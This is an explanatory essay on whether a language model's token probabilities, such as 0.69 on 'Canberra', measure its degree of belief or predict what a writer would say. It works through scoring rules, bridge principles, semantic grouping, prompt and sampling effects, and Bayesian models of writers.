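# Token probabilities as degrees of belief or as predictions of what a writer would say

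## What the probability on an answer is, and two ways to read it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next piece of text a probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini use language models to build their answers one piece at a time. When the next piece is the answer to a factual question, its probability looks like a measure of confidence, and researchers often use it as one. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.69 and "Sydney" most of the rest. Canberra is the capital, but people often name Sydney by mistake because it is larger and better known.

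On the credence reading, 0.69 is the model's degree of belief that Canberra is the capital. On the writer-prediction reading, it is the model's estimate of how likely the text's writer is to write "Canberra" next, so a model could contain accurate information about the capital and still give "Sydney" a sizeable probability because some writers get it wrong. The number also may not be a belief at all, but only the result of a calculation over strings of characters.

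### Tokens, temperature, propositions and credences

The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or parts of words. (The Canberra case treats each city's name as one token, for simplicity.) The next-token probability is the probability the model gives to one token coming next, given the text so far. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how the number arises. The network first computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which may be positive or negative. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

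pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here xₖ is the score of token k and T is the temperature, which the user sets. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, these become about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. So in the Canberra case, the same model with the same prompt sometimes writes "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney".

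Changing the temperature setting changes a model's output probabilities, but it should not change what the model believes, if it believes anything. Keeling and Street take this as a reason for caution about reading confidence from a model's outputs. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature developers used in training, typically 1. The 0.69 is a probability at that temperature.

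The kind of model that produced the number also matters. Developers train a base model only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that they have trained further, on example answers or by reward, to act as an assistant. The argument below about training applies to base models, since further training changes the probabilities and their purpose.

A proposition is what a sentence claims. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" express the same proposition. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and a single token usually doesn't express a whole proposition. The credence reading therefore requires a rule for turning token probabilities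 into a probability for a proposition.

On the usual view, having a credence of 0.7 is also different from believing that a probability is 0.7. Someone who has tossed a weighted coin thousands of times may have a credence near 1 that its chance of landing heads is 0.7, and a credence of 0.7 that the next toss will land heads. Someone who half remembers a geography lesson may have a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia without holding any view about probabilities.

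Philosophers dispute this distinction. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that credences are beliefs about probabilities. On the traditional view, the degree belongs to the attitude, so two people can believe the same thing more or less strongly. Buchanan and Dogramaci put the degree in the content, so that a high credence in rain is a plain belief that rain is likely. By "likely" they mean how well the evidence supports rain, which can differ from physical chance. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed to decide whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin, and you don't know the result. The physical chance of heads on the next toss is 0 or 1, but the probability on your evidence is ½. Buchanan and Dogramaci concede that most epistemologists today reject their view.

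Whoever is right, the distinction separates two numbers that are easy to confuse in a language model. If a model writes "I am 69% sure that it is Canberra", the 69% is part of what the sentence claims. The 0.69 is the probability the model assigns to the token "Canberra", and it does not appear in the text.

The two readings differ over whether 0.69 belongs to a proposition about Australia or to one about a text. A supporter of the writer-prediction reading can accept that 0.69 is a credence of a sort, as long as the proposition is "the next token in this text is 'Canberra'". Keeling and Street allow that talk of a model's confidence could be shorthand for its token probabilities if people applied it only to propositions of that form. In practice, researchers apply it to claims about films, geography and medicine.

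### What training makes the number match

Developers train a base model by showing it text and penalising its predictions. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log q(next token)

The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

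Suppose that the only continuations of "The capital of Australia is" are "Canberra" and "Sydney", and that a fraction p of texts continue with "Canberra". If the model gives "Canberra" the probability q, its expected loss at that point is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is zero only when q = p. It is negative below that point and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency of the continuation. With p = 0.69 and natural logarithms, a model that puts 0.50 on "Canberra" has an expected loss of 0.693, one that puts 0.69 on it has a loss of 0.619, and one that puts 0.99 on it has a loss of 1.435. The model with 0.99 does slightly better on the 69 texts in every hundred that name Canberra, and much worse on the 31 that name Sydney. Similarly, for any number of possible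 tokens, the expected loss is lowest when all the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which the continuations follow that text.

Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. Under the definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a forecaster gets the best expected score only by issuing the true distribution of the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery add that such rules encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest. The credence reading can then seem to follow from the mathematics, since if log loss gets honest probabilities from weather forecasters, it should get them from language models too.

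A scoring rule elicits a forecaster's probabilities for the event that determines the score. A weather forecaster is scored on whether it rains, and a base model on which token comes next in a document. If the document names Sydney as Australia's capital, the model scores better the more probability it put on "Sydney", even though the document is wrong. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the capital is Canberra but knows that 31% of texts name Sydney and the rest name Canberra. Under log loss, the forecaster should put 0.69 on "Canberra", and putting 1 on it would bring an infinite loss the first time "Sydney" came up. Training therefore pushes a base model's probabilities towards how often each token comes next in texts, whether or not those texts are correct.

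Several writers have drawn the same distinction. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) uses separate symbols for how often a text should appear in a collection of writing and for the probability that the text is true. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) separate the probability of a piece of text from the probability of an event in the world, and argue that the two match only if the training texts report events faithfully. Ordinary writing doesn't meet this condition even when nobody is mistaken. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

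In practice, training reaches this target only approximately. Most long passages occur once or never in the training data, so the model must estimate their frequencies from similar texts. Even so, base models typically come close on next tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a simple correction to the model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has probably already made it.

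### Can a text predictor have beliefs about the world?

The 0.69 may be more than a prediction about writing, because keeping track of what is true could be a good means of predicting the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make this point in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, against critics such as Shanahan. They quote his 2022 remark that a bare language model "just models what words are likely to follow from what other words", and therefore cannot be sensitive to truth. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about the companies she invests in to make a profit.

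*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a reason that is specific to text. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a system that modelled writers but not the world around them would predict their writing badly. For example, it would struggle to predict the chapter on parliament in a travel guide to Canberra without information about where parliament sits. The authors expect a capable model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in most detail and distant matters in less.

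I find the investor comparison persuasive as far as it goes, but it also shows how little follows about the 0.69.

The investor's purchases depend on her beliefs, but also on her appetite for risk and how much money she has, so the size of a purchase is not her degree of belief in anything. Likewise, a language model could combine accurate information about Australia with information about who makes mistakes, and output a number that measures neither by itself. Showing that a model has beliefs would therefore not show that 0.69 is its degree of belief in an answer.

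*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is an early statement of the writer-prediction reading. In a small experiment, Andreas generated 10,000 short documents from three types of imaginary author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. He then trained a small network to predict the documents without telling it who had written what. Of the documents the network generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only the author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state halfway through a document. Andreas concludes that such a model, as a whole, need not hold any belief about a given proposition, since the beliefs belong to the authors it is modelling. The experiment shows that tracking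 authors can be enough to predict text, but it cannot show that models trained on real writing track nothing else, because the toy documents held no clue to which propositions were true.

Hofweber and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about base models by a different route. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal states are defective only if they make its predictions of text worse. On their view, even an accurate internal picture of the world therefore does not amount to belief. They think post-training can change this, because human raters can reward truthful answers and so give the model's states a new standard to meet. Levinstein and Herrmann would presumably answer that the investor's beliefs are also valuable because they are useful. The central question is whether a state that tracks the truth for the sake of something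 else counts as a belief, and measuring token probabilities will not settle it.

Some argue that there is no belief at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only through the intentions of whoever uses them. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that language models lack such intentions, so the models' outputs mean nothing, although people can still learn true things from them. If they are right, "Canberra" in a model's output does not refer to a city, and the probability of 0.69 cannot be confidence in a claim about one.

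Recent evidence supports belief as a useful description of what capable models do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about kidney disease in patients, hidden roles in the game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each domain, they posed 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. The study does not settle how to read the 0.69, because Smolin and Wilder used the models' written responses and not their token probabilities. It also does not meet Keeling and Street's stricter standard, on which a credence is a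 real internal state that helps to cause behaviour. In 2024 they judged it plausible but unproven that language models have such states.

### What depends on the choice

The two readings matter to someone who uses the probability to spot made-up answers. On the credence reading, a low probability is a sign that the model is unsure. It may only mean, on the writer-prediction reading, that authors disagree or word the answer in many ways. A high probability on that reading also gives little assurance that the answer is correct, since a mistake that nearly every author makes will get one.

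Forecasters face a different problem, because the probability a model assigns to an answer can differ from the chance of the event. Wagner and Abend use the example of a weighted coin that lands heads more often than tails. Text about coin tosses may mention heads more often than coins land heads, and a model that continues such text will do the same. If the prompt asks for a prediction, the most accurate policy is to say "heads" every time, which pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1 even if the coin's chance of heads is 0.6. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer, though they grant that models often do this poorly.

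The choice of reading matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model said something it did not believe. Suppose the random draw picks "Sydney". The credence reading implies that the model has written something it considers probably false, which begins to look like a lie. If the model was instead predicting a writer, it has continued the text as a mistaken author would, and the 0.69 is no evidence of dishonesty. Accurate probabilities would not remove the difficulty. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Lin and colleagues that a model could give well-matched probabilities by imitating a person who does.

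Someone with a probability such as 0.69 can work through these difficulties in order. The first step is to make sure the probability covers the claim in any wording an author might use. The next is to consider the implied writer, the kind of author that the text so far makes likely, and then to run tests that separate doubt about the fact from differences between writers. After that, they can check calibration, which is whether answers given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, and ask the model to judge its own answer. If the model is post-trained, they can then consider the effects of that training. The last step is to test whether the number behaves as a degree of belief should, for instance by fitting with the model's probabilities for related claims. It is clear what anyone may conclude from the number only after these steps.

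## Turning token probabilities into a probability for a claim

A model can answer the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" in many ways, and it gives each of them its own probability. On the credence reading, the number to find is the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. On the writer-prediction reading, it is the chance that the writer will agree, in whatever words. Neither is the probability of a single token. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

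| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| Sure | 0.05 |
| No | 0.20 |
| Probably | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

Several rules turn such a list into one number, and for this list their results run from 0.50 to 0.76.

### Three bridge principles

Keeling and Street use the name "bridge principle" for a rule that links a model's output probabilities to its credences. They discuss three and reject them all. The simple bridge principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence:

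cr(X) = P(Yes | question whether X)

In the example, this gives 0.50. Keeling and Street object that the tokens "yes" and "Sure" can also express agreement, and that nothing justifies counting one of these tokens and ignoring the others.

The additive bridge principle counts them all:

cr(X) = sum of P(t | question whether X) over every token t that means yes

This gives 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.65. Models also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the totals for yes and no (here 0.65 and 0.20) add up to less than 1. If the total for yes fell, the model might have become less sure about Canberra, or only more likely to produce an unrelated token.

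The normalised bridge principle leaves irrelevant tokens out of the comparison:

cr(X) = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

The result is 0.65 / 0.85, or about 0.76. The rule drops "triangle" because that word carries no information about the model's confidence. But it also drops "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express attitudes to the claim. Keeling and Street argue that if "Yes" counts because of what it means, these words should count too.

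On the writer-prediction reading, the three results are compatible. The chance that the answer starts with the token "Yes" is 0.50, the chance that the writer agrees outright is 0.65, and the chance that the writer agrees, given that they say either yes or no, is 0.76. The credence reading requires choosing one of these numbers, because a model cannot have three different degrees of belief in the same claim.

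Looking only at the first token can also mislead, since an answer that opens with "No" may continue "No doubt about it". Scoring whole answers avoids this, but the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and this product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014. Keeling and Street also note that there are infinitely many ways to say yes at length, so nobody can list them all.

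### How should "probably" count?

Hofweber and colleagues defend a version of the normalised rule, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The prompt is "Is it the case that p?" The total probability of all answers that assent to p is as(p), and it includes longer answers such as "I couldn't agree more". The total for all answers that dissent is ds(p). Then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

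For Canberra this is again 0.76. They also suggest a shortcut that uses only "yes" and "no". If only the capitalised tokens count, the shortcut gives 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71. How close it comes to the full calculation depends on the model. A researcher could instead tell the model to answer only yes or no, but this changes the text the model continues and so may change the probabilities.

They deliberately leave out hedged answers. On their analysis, someone who says "I am quite sure that p" assents to p and also comments on their own state of mind. Such comments should match the speaker's confidence, so someone who says "I am certain" with a middling credence has made a mistake. To find out whether a model makes this mistake, a researcher has to measure its credence without using the hedges, because otherwise the two would partly agree by construction.

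This is a reason to drop "Probably" but not "Yes", so it answers the charge of inconsistency. It does not show that the remaining answers measure confidence accurately. In the Canberra example, the choice makes little difference to the result. Counting "Probably" as a full yes gives 0.75 / 0.95, or 0.79. Counting it as seven-tenths of a yes and three-tenths of a no gives 0.72 / 0.95, or 0.76, the same as leaving it out.

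A more cautious model's answers are harder to convert into a probability. Suppose it gives "Probably" 0.80, "Yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.02. The Minimal Assent Connection gives 0.10 / 0.12, or 0.83, which leaves out the 0.80 on "Probably". Counting "Probably" as seven-tenths of a yes gives 0.72, and counting it as a full yes gives 0.98. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence the word expresses. The weight for "Probably" would have to come from outside the token probabilities, for instance from a study of how confident people are when they say "probably". Without such a weight, reporting that the model mostly hedges is more informative than reporting a ratio.

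Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their definition to "revealed belief", the belief shown in answers to questions. The definition fails for a model that has learned to lie, because such a model could give "Yes" a high probability while believing the opposite. They leave open whether one can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. Their definition doesn't require the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. They treat whether the credences do so as a test of the model's rationality.

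### Competition between wordings

The difference between a wording and a claim caused trouble early on in multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. People choose the whirlpool bath. A language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including "Bathtub", which is not an option. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can get a higher probability. In another example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it preferred "Canada".

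One way to correct for rare wording is to divide the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With this correction, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on one of elementary science. On an easier science test, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%, perhaps because many of the right answers were stock phrases that already had a high probability.

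The corrected score can rank answers, but it is not a probability. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that it can exceed 1 and that it penalises an answer that fits many different questions.

Wiegreffe and colleagues showed that competition from wordings outside the list cannot change which option wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other wordings share the remaining 0.10. Even if they were all synonyms of "puddle", counting them would raise that option only to 0.45.

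In the Canberra example, "Yes" leads "No" by 0.30, and the other tokens also total 0.30, so the two answers could tie if all those tokens meant no. Grouping the three tokens that mean yes widens the lead to 0.45 and leaves only 0.15 unassigned, so yes wins whatever the remaining tokens mean. The share of answers that mean yes is at least 0.65, and it rises to 0.80 if "Probably" and all the other remaining tokens also count as yes.

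Another way to reduce competition is to show the options in the prompt. With a lettered list and one worked example, all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested put nearly all their probability on the listed letters. Accuracy did not always improve, and two of the base models did best when the prompt omitted the options. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to about 67% on average. A high total therefore mostly indicates that the model is following the format, and is poor evidence that it can answer the question correctly.

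### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

An open question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has no list of options, but researchers can sample many answers and group those that mean the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) grouped answers by automatic clustering, which gives a noisy estimate, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues. Suppose that 100 samples contain 45 answers of "Canberra", 24 of "It's Canberra" and 31 of "Sydney". The semantic confidence is the share of answers with the most common meaning, here 0.69. The standard error from sampling is about 0.05, and would be about 0.15 with ten samples.

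Grouping phrases by meaning removes differences in wording that don't matter. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) imagines a medical model that gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase has changed, but the total for urgent treatment is 0.60 both times.

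Someone still has to decide which answers mean the same thing. "Canberra" and "Canberra, I think" name the same city with different confidence, which raises the same problem as "probably". Dixon points out that two defensible ways of grouping the same answers can give different distributions. Repeating the measurement will not reveal a bad grouping, because each repetition includes the same mistake.

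Dixon also recommends reporting how much probability falls outside the groups, because rescaling magnifies errors when the groups cover little of the probability. If the groups cover at least a share m of the probability, and errors in grouping and scoring add up to e, which is smaller than m, then the errors in the rescaled probabilities add up to at most 2e / m. With e = 0.03, this limit is 0.075 if the groups cover 0.80 of the probability and 0.30 if they cover 0.20. For the cautious model above, whose outright answers cover only 0.12, the limit would be 0.50, which is too loose to be much use.

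Grouping equivalent answers perfectly would still not explain why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's confidence in it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines credence over groups of equivalent answers and explicitly assumes that the model produces answers from each group as often as its credence in that group implies. If the measured numbers are incoherent, either the credences are incoherent or the assumption is false.

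Keeling and Street's sceptical case rests largely on this gap between answer frequencies and credences. They grant that the frequencies might reveal credences under the right conditions, but they know of no mechanism that would make them do so reliably. They conclude that statements about models' credences may be generally false even if models have credences. The lack of a known mechanism does not establish that the frequencies mislead. If one model names the right film director in 95 samples out of 100 and another does so in 40, the two differ in some way, but Keeling and Street's point is that nobody has shown that they differ in confidence.

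### Distortions from the prompt and the settings

A model may favour an option because of its position in the list or the letter attached to it. Swapping the options reveals this. Suppose the model gives "A" 0.80 when Canberra is option A, and gives "B" 0.60 when Canberra is option B. The odds on Canberra have fallen from 4 to 1.5. If a preference for the first option multiplies its odds by a constant b, and r is the odds on Canberra without that preference, then r × b = 4 and r / b = 1.5. Multiplying the equations gives r² = 6, so r is about 2.45, or a probability of 0.71. Swapping changes both the letter and the position, so to separate their effects, a researcher can keep the order and exchange only the letters.

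Worked examples in the prompt can similarly bias the model towards answers that appear often or late among them. Holtzman and colleagues describe a correction by Zhao and colleagues (2021), who gave the model an input with no content and adjusted its scores so that every answer was equally likely for that input.

Keeling and Street note that paraphrasing a question can also change the probability. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, although they ask the same thing. A credence in the claim should not depend on which wording the researcher uses. The difference is less surprising if the probabilities are predictions of what a writer would say, since the two wordings may belong to different kinds of text.

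One precaution is to fix a set of paraphrases in advance and report both the average and the spread of their probabilities. Keeling and Street reply that averaging needs its own justification, because the average of several doubtful measurements is not by itself a credence.

How far the probabilities move depends on what changes in the prompt. Dixon tested two OpenAI models on 24 artificial cases and set a limit on how far the final probabilities could move before they counted as different. Paraphrases stayed within the limit in 94% of trials for one model and 100% for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers, without changing the information, reduced these rates to 71% and 81%. In a related test with contradictory evidence, the estimates moved in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so the stability wasn't just a result of the models ignoring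 the prompt. The samples are small, but the results suggest that testing only paraphrases will miss some of the instability.

Lowering the temperature favours claims with one standard wording over claims with several. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability before rescaling. In the Canberra example, this raises the result of the Minimal Assent Connection from 0.76 to 0.87. If the model had put the whole 0.65 on a single "Yes", the result would have been 0.91.

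Truncated sampling discards unlikely tokens before the random draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds p. With k = 2, only "Yes" and "No" remain, and "Yes" comes up about 71% of the time. With p = 0.4, only "Yes" remains, so 100 samples all give the same answer and the model looks certain. Keeling and Street recommend sampling at the training temperature with p = 1, which removes nothing. Some services report only the few most likely tokens, whatever the settings. In such cases, Dixon treats the probability of a missing answer as unknown rather than zero.

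### From the probability of an answer to the probability of a claim

Even with careful grouping and neutral settings, the result is a probability about answers, which recent experiments show can be far from the probability that a claim is true. Dixon built cases in which a formula fixed the correct probability of each of three states, then compared these with the models' probabilities for the matching phrases. The uncertainty in the raw phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty (about −0.001). After Dixon fitted a correction on separate cases, the correlation rose to 0.74, so the phrase probabilities did contain useful information, but it could not be read from them directly.

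*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives an example of how token probabilities can go wrong. A model put almost all its probability on one state of a financial market, while a reference calculation favoured another. The prompt contained two phrases typical of the state the model chose, "normal funding" and "elevated volatility". The reference calculation combined all five pieces of evidence with the starting probabilities.

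A fitted correction helps a forecaster, but it cannot show what the model believed. Dixon fitted the correction to the right answers, so it would improve the numbers whether the model had judged poorly or had expressed a good judgement badly. Dixon does not claim to have measured an inner belief.

Low token probabilities need particular care because many acceptable continuations share the total probability. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small base model that assigns "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The paper rescales the odds by the number of plausible continuations, roughly 53 and 61, and reports 0.58 and 0.001. Multiplying the odds by 53 and 61 actually gives about 0.23 and 0.002, but the contrast is still clear. The rescaled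 number estimates whether a word is an acceptable continuation, which is closer to a judgement about computers than the raw probability is, though false statements can be acceptable continuations too.

The model's probabilities can also be wrong as predictions of what a writer would say. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the probabilities from Pythia, a family of base models, with the share of people who supplied each word when completing a sentence. Pythia gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people supplied, and adjusting for the different range of possible responses did not remove the shortfall. The comparison is imperfect because people in an experiment may choose the obvious word more often than writers do. It is still a reason not to take 0.76 as the exact share of people who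 would say yes.

Even if 0.76 is an accurate and stable probability that the answer means yes, it may still be a prediction of what a writer would say. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy about tokens implies nothing about the truth of a claim. The 0.76 could reflect the model's uncertainty about Canberra, or the model could represent the right answer and predict that 24% of the writers who say yes or no will get it wrong.

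## Working out whose answer the probability describes

A short formula shows how doubt about the capital and expected mistakes by writers combine into a probability such as 0.69, and why neither can be worked out from that number alone.

### Combining the writer and the fact

Suppose the text so far leaves open both what kind of person is writing and which city is the capital. A model that took account of both would add up every combination:

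P(answer | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(fact | text) × P(writer gives that answer | fact)

The sum runs over kinds of writer and possible facts. P(writer | text) is the probability that a given kind of writer produced the text. P(fact | text) is the model's credence in a possible fact, for instance that Canberra is the capital. The last term is how often such a writer would give the answer if that were the fact. The formula gives the value a good predictor should output, but a network could reach that value without storing the three terms separately.

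Andreas's experiment with imaginary authors suggests that a model can estimate the writer term from the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a kind of writer given the text is proportional to how common that kind is, multiplied by how likely they are to produce the text. Suppose casual posters and encyclopaedia editors are equally common, but casual posters are three times as likely to write the words so far. Then the probability that the writer is a casual poster is 0.75. If 40% of casual posters write "Sydney" whatever the true capital is, and everyone else names the true capital, the probability that the writer would put "Sydney" regardless is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30.

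Now take a model with a credence of 0.98 that the capital is Canberra and 0.02 that it is Sydney. It expects "Canberra" only from the 70% of writers who name the true capital:

P("Canberra") = 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686

Of the 0.314 left for "Sydney", 0.300 comes from writers who would put "Sydney" anyway, and only 0.014 from the model's own doubt.

Another model might have a credence of just 0.69 in Canberra, but expect every writer to know the capital and name it. It gives "Canberra" 1 × 0.69 = 0.69. One model is nearly certain of the capital and the other is quite unsure, yet their outputs are practically the same. Other combinations give 0.69 as well:

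| Credence in Canberra | Writers who put "Sydney" regardless | Writers who put "Canberra" regardless | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 30% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 14% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 0.00 | 0% | 69% | 0.69 |

In the last row, the model is certain that the capital is Sydney but expects 69% of writers to name Canberra by mistake. So without some information about the writers, a token probability of 0.69 puts no lower limit on the model's credence that Canberra is the capital. The credence must be at least 0.69 in the other three rows, where nobody names Canberra unless it is the capital. Experimenters can distinguish some of these combinations of credence and expectations about writers by asking the same question in texts that imply different kinds of writers.

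### When the writer and the fact are connected

The formula assumes that the writer and the fact are independent given the text, so that learning who is writing would not change the probability of the fact. This is reasonable at the start of a text about a capital city, since Canberra is no more likely to be the capital when an editor is writing. It fails for a post that opens with "We won!" and goes on to name the winner of a match, because whichever team the writer supports probably won. The general formula uses a separate probability of the fact for each kind of writer:

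P(answer | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(fact | writer, text) × P(writer gives that answer | fact)

The model's overall credence is now an average over the possible writers. Two models can have the same average and the same expectations about who is writing, yet predict different answers.

A writer's own statements also break the independence. Suppose the text already contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and a model with a credence of 0.98 in Canberra has to predict what the same writer will put next time. By Bayes' rule, there is a 96% chance that this is one of the writers who put "Sydney" regardless, and the credence in Canberra should fall only to 0.94. If the capital is Canberra, this writer cannot be one who names the true capital, so the probability of "Canberra" next time is 0. The simpler formula gives 0.04 because it still includes the case where the capital is Canberra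 and the writer names it. The error is small here but can grow in a long text where the writer has made many claims, so the simpler formula is safest for short, neutral prompts.

### Three cases with a coin

Wagner and Abend analyse the writer's part in more detail. In their account, a writer has beliefs about the world and an aim that turns those beliefs into words. They use their weighted coin to ask, in three cases, whether the probability of the word "heads" should equal the chance that the coin lands heads. Suppose again that this chance is 0.6.

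A writer can report the same result as "Heads" or as "The coin landed on heads". How the model divides probability between these two strings reflects phrasing, not the coin. Adding the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing removes this problem, but the total still depends on what the writer saw and wants to do.

If the text makes clear that the writer watched the toss and always reports the result truthfully, the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, the same as its probability that the coin landed heads. Its only uncertainty is about how the coin landed. The two probabilities can differ if the writer sees badly, lies, or thinks the result too obvious to mention. For example, if one writer in ten reports the wrong side, the probability of "heads" becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

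**A writer who must guess.** If the writer did not see the toss, the probability of "heads" depends on how they choose a guess. Wagner and Abend add up the possible aims:

P("heads" | text) = Σ P(aim | text) × P(a writer with that aim says "heads")

They give two conditions that together make this probability equal the coin's chance of heads. The first is correct belief, meaning the writer's own estimate is 0.6. The second is faithful reporting, meaning the writer says "heads" as often as that estimate implies, here 60% of the time.

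A writer who wants to be right has no reason to report in that way. If they say "heads" a fraction s of the time, their expected accuracy is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

When the chance of heads is 60%, a writer's chance of guessing correctly rises from 52% if they say "heads" 60% of the time to 60% if they always say it. A model predicting a writer who always says "heads" should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that real people often add some randomness to their guesses. If a quarter of writers guess in proportion to the chances and the rest always say "heads", the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 = 0.90.

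The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because errors can cancel. Suppose one writer in five always says "heads", and the others wrongly believe the coin is fair and pick a side at random. The probability of "heads" is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which matches the coin even though neither condition holds. So a match on one question is weak evidence that the model's probabilities track events in general.

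The guessing case also applies to Canberra. The model with a credence of 0.69 gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.69 only because it expected writers who knew the capital. If it expected a writer who had the same information as itself and wrote down a best guess, it should give "Canberra" a probability near 1. A model can therefore give an answer a very high probability while having considerable doubt about it. Asking for a stated probability, as Wagner and Abend recommend, removes the conflict between accuracy and faithful reporting, because the writer can be accurate by reporting the estimate itself.

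### What people write, what people think and what is true

Writers can also distort the number without making any mistakes. Researchers use the name reporting bias for the tendency to leave out the obvious, such as the yellow of a banana. Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 5% of yellow bananas and 60% of green ones. Among mentions of colour, the share that say "green" is

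(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57

Every writer in this example is truthful and well informed, yet the most common description is wrong for most bananas.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, compared the colours that language models gave to objects with the colours in text and with human judgments. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the text than with the human judgments. On average, the models amplified the bias in the text by about 5% for objects with one typical colour and 6% for objects with a few, and reduced it very slightly for objects that can be any colour. These models were much smaller than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed. The bias should also be weaker in the Canberra case, because a writer who has begun "The capital of Australia is" has to name a city.

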